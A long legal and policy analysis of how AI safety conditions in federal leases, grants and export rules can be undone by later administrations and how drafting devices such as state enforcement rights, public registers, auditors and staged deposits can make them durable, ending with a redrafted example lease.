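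An official can ignore a breach without even writing a letter. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners wanted the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of unapproved drugs in executions. The Supreme Court held that judges should normally presume they can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. Courts can review such a decision if a statute sets enforcement rules for the agency, and perhaps if the agency abandons its legal responsibilities altogether. Few contract clauses would come close to either exception.

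Inaction can also weaken the duty for the next administration. In *DeVito v. United States* (1969), a contractor missed a delivery date, and the government let it keep working before ending the contract. The court held that the government had waited too long and given up its right to terminate over the missed date. The government could have set a new deadline instead. Similarly, a landlord that has tolerated late incident reports would have trouble evicting a tenant over them, but it could probably set a new deadline for future reports.

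Cutting staff is the quietest method because it leaves the duty, the contract and even the official policy in place. In the previous section's example, a tenant saved $15 million by hiding an incident but faced an expected loss of $23.25 million from agreed damages and a delayed building phase, given a 50% chance that the agency would find out. If the agency loses most of its inspectors and that chance falls to 10%, the expected loss falls to $4.65 million and the tenant gains by hiding the incident. The two remedies deter hiding only if the chance of discovery is above about 32%.

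A later administration can quickly cut the staff who enforce a condition. A plan that became public in February 2025 would have cut the Labor Department's contractor-compliance office from almost 500 employees to about 50. Anyone monitoring an AI condition should ask each year how many inspectors the agency employs, when they last carried out an inspection, and what they found. If the agency can't answer the last two questions, the condition may already have ended in practice.

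### The DNA-screening condition

The closest parallel to an AI safety condition is a funding condition on synthetic DNA, which laboratories can order online and which someone could use to build a dangerous virus. In April 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, which Executive Order 14110 had called for. Researchers with federal life-science funding would have to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened their orders and customers. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* cites estimates that about three-quarters of American customers receive federal funds, so the condition could reach much of the market.

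The 2024 framework survived the revocation of the order that created it. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Frequently Asked Questions* notes that agencies had already written the requirement into their funding policies, which were due to apply from April 26, 2025. But the system for checking suppliers was incomplete. Suppliers vouched for their own compliance under the framework. The order had also told federal agencies to develop technical standards and stress tests, but *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* reports that they had produced neither by the time President Trump revoked it.

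On May 5, nine days after the start date, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. They missed the deadline by 15 months. In June 2026 the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) was still asking whether a replacement existed.

People disagreed about which rules applied in the meantime. The history of screening policies treats the May order as rescinding the framework and reports confusion among academic researchers. The Center for Health Security found no explicit rescission. Its reading fits better with the government's page, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, which states that agencies "will revise or replace" the framework. But the page didn't make clear whether anyone would enforce the framework, which researchers needed to know when deciding where to buy DNA.

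Many suppliers kept screening voluntarily, because an industry group had set its own standards in 2009. But in a 2024 test, 36 of 38 companies supplied disguised fragments from which a skilled person could have reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus. The industry group called the test misleading because the orders came from people linked to well-known laboratories at MIT.

The White House finally issued a replacement on November 5, 2026, and it is stricter than the original:

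| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that suppliers screen | Their own statement | Screening systems verified by NIST, the federal standards institute |
| Shortest sequence they must screen | 200 nucleotides, falling to 50 in October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| How long they keep records | At least 3 years | At least 8 years |
| DNA printers in laboratories | Rules on sales, with built-in screening from October 2026 | New machines must refuse jobs that a verified system hasn't authorized |
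| Penalty for a funded researcher | Left largely to the funding agencies | Loss of funds and up to five years' exclusion |

According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the policy should be in full force in October 2027, two and a half years after the first framework's start date. The old framework would have brought in 50-nucleotide screening a year earlier, but nobody would have checked it. Whether the wait was worthwhile depends on how well NIST carries out its duties, which are "subject to the availability of funding". In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, 王 (2026) says Drew Endy of Stanford University worries that NIST has a great deal to do in a short time without assured money. Kevin Esvelt of MIT adds in the same article that an attacker could order short pieces from several suppliers and join them.

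The new policy still covers only recipients of federal money, and a later President can revise it. The advocacy group ARI asked for outside audits and stress tests in its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), and the government has now largely adopted them. NTI wants Congress to extend verified screening to every supplier, and bills to do so are pending in both chambers.

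A related policy handled the gap better. New federal rules on research that could make pathogens more dangerous were due to take effect on May 6, 2025, and the order of May 5 displaced them. But NIH told scientists in its *Implementation Update* (2025) to pause the most dangerous experiments until a new policy was ready. The government published that policy in July 2026, about ten months late, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). Scientists lost time, but the most dangerous work was still restricted during the delay.

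### How much safer a statute is

A President cannot repeal a statute alone but can decline to enforce it. In 2024 Congress ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the video app TikTok or lose access to the American market. The Supreme Court upheld the law on January 17, 2025, and it took effect two days later. On January 20 President Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it for 75 days. He extended the pause several times, until a deal closed a year later. The statute allowed only one delay of up to 90 days, and only if a sale was well under way. The Attorney General also assured companies such as Apple and Google in writing that they would not be liable for carrying the app.

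Legislatures can weaken their own laws too, and AI laws have been weakened or delayed before taking effect. In a special session in August 2025, Colorado's legislature postponed the state's law on high-risk AI from February to June 2026. New York cut the fines in its RAISE Act nine months before the act was due to apply. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the new date would be August 2028. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member governments agreed on a delay in May 2026. The main duties on general-purpose models kept their original dates.

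These changes were slower and more public than the end of Executive Order 14141, because Colorado's legislators had to vote and the Commission needed the agreement of two other institutions. Opponents knew about the changes in advance and could argue against them. State laws have a further advantage, because California's Attorney General doesn't work for the President and can enforce SB 53 even if the federal government objects, unless Congress overrides the law.

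### Keeping the clause and reversing its content

A new administration may reverse what a condition requires and keep using government contracts to enforce it. The order that revoked Executive Order 11246 also created the certification on diversity programs that the Fourth Circuit refused to block. For decades, contractors had promised in their contracts to take affirmative action for minorities and women. Under the new certification, they could face fraud claims over diversity efforts that the government considered illegal.

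Grant terms have changed even faster. On April 21, 2025, the National Institutes of Health began requiring every recipient to certify that it would not run programs that "advance or promote diversity, equity, and inclusion". It withdrew the requirement on June 12, according to FASEB's *Washington Update* (2025). A university that signed awards in March, May and July could have faced different terms each time.

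The example lease could change in the same way. If it requires the tenant to follow the current version of a security standard, a later official can change the tenant's duties by rewriting the standard. An administration could keep the clause on evaluators' access but send them to look for political bias instead of dangerous capabilities. It could also demand that the published safety framework include a promise never to refuse a lawful government request, similar to the ban on refusals in GSA's first draft clause.

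Rewriting a duty can be worse than revoking it. When a duty ends, a developer that believes in it can keep following it, and nothing in the July 2025 order stopped anyone from protecting model weights. But a rewritten duty can require the developer to remove a safeguard it would have kept. The government usually can't impose such a change on a signed lease unless the lease allows it, but it can ask for one when the tenant needs something, such as approval for another building. Before signing, Birch could have refused the new term and lost at most the $120 million the federal site was worth to it. Once it has spent $2 billion on a data center it can't move, it could lose far more by refusing.

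## Making a condition harder to undo

Birch, the invented developer, has some legal protection if the government goes back on its lease. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Winstar Corp* (1996), which arose from the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. By 1988 the federal fund that insured deposits at savings banks, or thrifts, was insolvent by more than $50 billion. Regulators couldn't afford to pay off the depositors of every failed thrift, so they persuaded healthy thrifts to take over failing ones. For example, a buyer that took on $100 million of debts and assets worth $80 million could count the $20 million gap as "goodwill" toward its required reserves. In 1989 Congress stopped thrifts from counting goodwill this way. Three thrifts sued, including two that regulators had seized for failing to meet the new requirements.

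The government had two main defenses. Under the unmistakability doctrine, courts won't read a contract as surrendering a sovereign power, such as the power to tax, unless it does so in unmistakable terms. Under the sovereign-acts doctrine, the government isn't liable when a law or order aimed at the public in general happens to disrupt one of its contracts. In *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), a man who had bought silk from the Army's Ordnance Department got no compensation when a federal embargo on shipping silk by rail delayed the delivery and prices fell in the meantime.

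The thrifts won by seven votes to two. Justice David Souter, writing for four of the seven, reasoned that the thrifts were seeking damages rather than an exemption from the new law, and that the regulators owed damages because they had accepted the risk that the law would change. The other three thought the regulators' promise was unmistakable anyway. The sovereign-acts defense failed too, since the contracts had provided for a change in the law.

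Congress can therefore change the rules for Birch's data center, but the government may have to pay Birch if it promised in the lease not to require more. Suppose the lease states that its security standard "will satisfy all federal requirements" for 25 years, and Congress then passes a stricter law that costs Birch another $90 million. Birch would have to obey the law but could ask the government for the $90 million. Souter conceded that such agreements can deter regulation by making it more expensive. An agency should avoid this liability by writing into the lease that the tenant bears the cost of later laws.

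### When both sides want the duty gone

*Winstar* protects a company when the government breaks a promise to it. It doesn't stop the government and a tenant from agreeing to drop a safety duty. The tenant owes that duty to the government, and in contract law whoever is owed a duty can usually waive it.

An old rule makes it slightly harder to waive a condition. In *Royal Indemnity Co. v. United States* (1941), a tax collector had released a bond that guaranteed a taxpayer's debt. The Supreme Court held the release void because officials can give up the government's rights only if Congress has authorized them to. A later administration could cite this rule to refuse to honor a waiver, so a cautious tenant might ask for proof of the official's authority. But an agency that has the power to sign a lease can usually amend it, and if the tenant pays slightly more rent in return, the waiver looks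 like an ordinary bargain.

The lease could forbid waivers, but its two parties could agree to delete that clause. Courts have also found that parties waived a no-waiver clause by ignoring it. To keep the two parties from waiving a duty together, a drafter has to give a third party a role in the agreement or get Congress to write the duty into a statute.

### Five ways to involve an outsider

The strongest way to make a condition hard to undo is to give a third party the right to enforce it. A landowner who wants to preserve a farm can give a land trust a conservation easement, which lets the trust stop anyone from building there. A later owner and a developer can't agree to drop the limit, because the right to enforce it belongs to the trust. The Uniform Conservation Easement Act, a model law from 1981 that many states have adopted, also allows the easement to name a second charity or public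 body that can enforce it if the trust doesn't.

An agency probably can't grant an easement over federal land for this purpose without permission from Congress, but it can write a similar right into the lease. The lease could name the state where the site is as a beneficiary entitled to enforce the safety duties against the tenant. The county in *Astra* lost partly because nothing in the agreements let it sue. The lease should also say that the state must consent to any change in those duties. Otherwise, under the usual rules of contract law, the agency and the tenant could change them at any time before the state had relied on them or sued.

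Idaho has had something like this veto since 1995. A court-approved settlement required the Energy Department to remove nuclear waste from what is now Idaho National Laboratory by set dates, and let the state block shipments of spent fuel if the department fell behind. The department fell behind, and for years the state's attorney general refused to admit fuel that the laboratory wanted for research. In 2019 the state let some in, in exchange for new commitments on waste. The laboratory is now one of the department's four AI data center sites.

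The Idaho agreement also shows the device's drawbacks. It delayed research, and a state can use its veto to bargain for things unrelated to safety. The device fails if the governor wants the data center's jobs more than its safety tests. A private watchdog would be harder to win over, but it might sue mainly to stop the data center, and federal courts would require it to show a concrete injury.

A public register is much cheaper. The 2021 infrastructure law requires federally funded projects to use American iron and steel, and an agency that wants to waive this requirement must first post a written explanation online and take comments for at least 15 days. An AI lease could require the same and provide that a waiver has no effect until the agency posts it. A tenant that wants a valid waiver would then have a reason to insist on publication. But a breach that an official ignores would not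 appear in the register.

Reports that only Congress can read are less useful. In August 2025, President Trump signed a law requiring the Commerce Department to report every year on export license applications for certain high-risk buyers, according to IPWatchdog's *New Law Requires Commerce to Report on Export of Key Tech* (2025). The report must list the applicant, product, buyer and decision. But according to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress*, everything except the overall statistics is exempt from public disclosure.

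A drafter who wants Congress to hear about a waiver in advance can copy the law on arms sales. Since 1976 the President has had to notify Congress before large sales, and Congress can block one with a joint resolution. Because the President can veto the resolution, blocking a sale normally takes two-thirds of both chambers, and Congress has never stopped a sale this way. Notice mostly provides delay and publicity, and an emergency exception can remove both. In 2019 the Trump administration declared an emergency to skip the waiting period for sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and Trump then vetoed three resolutions against them.

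An independent auditor makes it harder to hide a breach that nobody has formally waived. Under American securities law, an auditor that finds a serious illegal act must tell the company's board. If the board doesn't deal with it, the auditor formally reports this to the board, and the company has one business day to inform the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before the auditor must do so. A lease could require the auditor to send its findings to the state and the agency at the same time. Auditors can be expensive and still miss serious problems. Under a 2012 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, Facebook had to hire an outside assessor for its privacy program. In 2017 the assessor, PwC, found that the program had been effective during a period in which Facebook had learned that the firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data.

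The last device releases money in stages. Since 1977, coal companies have had to post a bond before they start a surface mine. Regulators return up to 60% once the company has refilled and graded the land, and the rest after plants have grown back. The company must advertise each request for release, and people whose interests it affects can object. Because the company has already posted the bond, it doesn't get its money back if officials do nothing, whereas it would escape a penalty that they had to collect. An official who is friendly to the company can still return the money early.

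### Putting the terms into a statute

The Mineral Leasing Act of 1920 requires federal mineral leases to make tenants follow the Interior Department's rules on miners' safety and to limit underground shifts to eight hours except in emergencies. Congress could write a similar law for AI in two pages. It would require every lease of federal land for a large AI data center, and perhaps every chip license, to include duties on model security and evaluator access.

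Such a law prevents joint waivers, because an official can't waive what Congress has made mandatory. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947), a federal agent had wrongly told Idaho farmers that the government's policy covered their reseeded wheat. The Supreme Court held that they couldn't recover, since anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that an official has exceeded his authority. A tenant would be in the same position if its government landlord sent a letter waiving a required term. Officials might not be able to avoid the term by omitting it from the lease, either. In *G. L. Christian & Associates v. United States* (1963), the Court of Claims read a required termination clause into an Army housing contract that had omitted it. Courts have applied that rule mainly to government purchases, so a statute on leases should state that the required terms apply even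 if the lease omits them.

A full regulatory statute applies more widely but has to settle many more questions. The discussion draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which Obernolte and Trahan (2026) released in June, opens its title on frontier AI with definitions and a section on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation before it sets out any duties. A law that attaches conditions to federal leases can use the agency's existing leasing office and contract remedies. Companies also have less reason to oppose such a law, since those that want no federal land lose nothing.

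For the same reason, it would leave out Dogwood. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would cover Dogwood if Dogwood's models were dangerous enough. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, the bill would give the government access to frontier models before release but would not let it block them. This is close to the example lease's second duty. The bill covers any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance on tasks that pose serious risks.

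The two kinds of statute are equally hard to repeal, and a bill of either kind usually needs 60 votes in the Senate. But a President who dislikes a conditions law can stop offering leases, which wouldn't free developers from a regulatory law. A conditions law is easier to pass mainly because Congress can include it in a larger bill. Congress can also use one to put existing agency practice into law, as it did with FedRAMP.

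### Bills that tie chips and land to security

The National Defense Authorization Act is the obvious larger bill, because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that by December 4, 2026, leaders of both chambers had agreed to add three chip-export bills to this year's version, and Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott had given the last approval needed. Congress had not yet voted on the final package.

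| Bill | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; let Congress review licenses for other advanced chips for 30 days | Agreed for the defense bill |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad | Agreed for the defense bill |
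| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment | Agreed for the defense bill |
| GAIN AI Act | Make chip sellers certify that American customers come first | Dropped from the 2025 defense bill |
| No AI Data Centers on Federal Lands Act | Ban large AI data centers on federal land and remove existing ones | Sent to a House committee in July |
| Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act | Halt new data centers until Congress passes AI safeguards | Sent to a Senate committee in March |

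A little-noticed part of the AI OVERWATCH Act comes closest to a statutory safety condition for frontier developers. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America’s Technological Dominance* (2025) describes how the House bill would speed up exports to allies for trusted American companies that meet security and ownership standards. Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports* reports that these companies could run restricted chips abroad without certain licenses if they kept ownership and control of the chips. A developer would accept the security standards to get faster exports, and no Commerce Secretary could offer the faster process without those standards. The bill would improve on BIS's current exemption for American-headquartered companies only if the final text includes the House's security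 standards.

The bill would also use the arms-sale model, and it shares that model's weakness. Lawmakers have already softened other parts of the bill. The version a House committee approved in January would have banned Blackwell sales for at least two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026). A measure included in the defense bill can still be removed before the vote. Faisal recounts that Nvidia and the White House got the GAIN AI Act removed from the 2025 package.

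The bills on land are blunter. *Rep. Tlaib introduces a bill to ban AI data centers* (Office of Rep. Rashida Tlaib, 2026) describes a permanent ban that includes military bases, which would leave no lease to attach a duty to. The AI Now Institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* proposes conditions as a fallback, including public ownership, renewable power and monthly reports. A private developer could hardly accept public ownership, and none of the conditions concerns the security of model weights. A two-page law requiring every lease to include a duty to secure model weights would be more modest than either proposal and more likely to change how a frontier developer behaves.

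### Conditions set by states

A federal waiver doesn't affect a condition that a state has set. The most valuable benefit most states can offer is a sales tax exemption for data center equipment. At a 6% tax rate, an exemption on $5 billion of servers is worth $300 million, more than twice what the federal site was worth to Birch. The owner saves again each time it replaces its chips. States already attach duties to these exemptions. Virginia has required minimum investment and well-paid jobs under a signed agreement, and Illinois has required data centers to become carbon-neutral or earn a green-building certificate. A state could also require data centers to meet a named standard for protecting model weights at the site.

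If Congress overrides state AI laws, the override may also block conditions that states attach to benefits. Two labor cases show the limits on such conditions. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), Wisconsin refused to buy from companies that had broken federal labor law three times in five years. The Supreme Court struck down the policy because the state was punishing misconduct already covered by federal law, rather than managing its own purchases. In *Boston Harbor* (1993), a Massachusetts agency required every contractor on a harbor cleanup to accept a labor agreement that banned strikes. The Court allowed the requirement because a private owner might have wanted the same term to get the job finished on time.

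A state that buys a chatbot for its hospitals could therefore probably still require a tested model after Congress overrode state AI laws, unless the federal statute also covered state purchases. Its legal position would be weaker if it refused to buy anything from a developer whose other models were untested. A condition on a tax exemption would be weaker still. In *Camps Newfound/Owatonna v. Town of Harrison* (1997), a case about interstate commerce, the Supreme Court held that a government granting a tax exemption isn't acting as a participant in the market. A state worried about pre-emption would do better to attach the duty to land it leases or products it buys, even though a tax exemption is worth more to developers.

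### The example lease, redrafted

Each device makes the lease less attractive to Birch, which stood to gain $60 million from signing the original. If the devices together cost it more than that, it will build elsewhere. The costs below are invented, except the deposit's, which is calculated from its terms. A tenant that borrows the $40 million deposit at 7% pays about $26 million in interest over a 25-year lease, if it gets back $10 million after each of the first three two-year periods and the last $10 million when the lease ends.

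| Device | Cost to Birch |
|---|---|
| Public register | $1m |
| Notice to Congress | $3m |
| Independent auditor | $15m |
| Deposit returned in stages | $26m |
| Enforcement by the state only | $10m |
| Enforcement by anyone affected | $30m |

With enforcement by anyone affected, the first four devices and this one cost $75 million, and Birch walks away. If only the state can enforce the duties, the total is $55 million and Birch signs. The redrafted lease therefore uses the narrower right and drops the unlawful ban on campaigning:

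1. The tenant shall protect the weights of every model it trains, stores or runs at the site to the named standard, give government evaluators access to each such model for 30 days before release, report the listed incidents, and publish and follow a safety framework.
2. The tenant owes these duties to the agency and to the State, and either may enforce them in court. No waiver or amendment of this lease's safety terms takes effect without the State's written consent.
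3. The agency shall post the lease, and every amendment and waiver with its reasons, on a public website. It may withhold details that would help an attacker. A waiver has no effect until the agency posts it.
4. The agency shall notify its oversight committees in Congress 30 days before a waiver takes effect. If waiting would endanger life, it may act at once, but the waiver ends after 14 days.
5. An auditor approved by the agency and the State shall check compliance every year for a single five-year term, after which they shall approve a different one. The auditor shall send its findings to both at the same time.
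6. The tenant shall deposit $40 million. The agency shall return a quarter after each of the first three two-year periods in which the auditor finds no serious breach left uncorrected, and the rest when the lease ends.
7. Every three years, after public comment, the agency may replace the security standard with one that protects the weights at least as well. This doesn't need the State's consent, but the State may challenge it in court.
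8. The tenant bears the cost of complying with later laws of general application.
9. The State's right to refuse consent ends after six years unless the agency and the State renew it.

Clause 2 is the most important, because without it the agency and the tenant could delete the others. It is also the most open to legal challenge. In *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), the D.C. Circuit held that a federal agency can't hand its decisions to state authorities unless Congress allows it. The agency would reply that it has given the state a contract right against the tenant and kept its own decisions, but the consent requirement makes that argument harder to defend. Congress could remove the doubt by giving states a say over AI leases. The AI Now Institute points out that Congress has already made federal facilities follow state air pollution rules under the Clean Air Act.

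### The case for leaving successors free

William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist whom Souter quoted in *Winstar*, held that one parliament can't bind the next. Leaving later governments free to change a rule is useful when technology changes quickly. For years, security rules required employees to change their passwords every few months. In 2017 the federal standards institute advised against routine changes, partly because people responded by choosing weak passwords. A 25-year lease signed in 2016 with the old rule locked in would have required the weaker practice until 2041.

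Companies can also come to depend on a bad rule. If Alder has already paid to meet a security standard that a new competitor can't afford, it has a reason to defend the standard even after engineers find a better one. The state might help Alder defend it if Alder's data center is a large local employer. Voters who elect a President to change AI policy also have a fair complaint if an earlier administration's contracts prevent that change.

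Clause 7 solves the password problem, since the agency can adopt a better standard without the state's permission. It doesn't fully address the complaint about democracy, because an administration that thinks the whole duty is mistaken still can't remove it without the state's consent. The six-year limit on the veto in clause 9 is a compromise. If a President's officials sign the lease in the third year of a term, the state's veto lasts through the next term and into the one after, when a new administration can end the duties with the tenant's agreement. Dangerous models may well appear after the veto expires. But if the agency made the veto permanent, it would be putting its own judgment about AI in 2027 ahead of the judgment of later officials, who will have seen how the technology developed.
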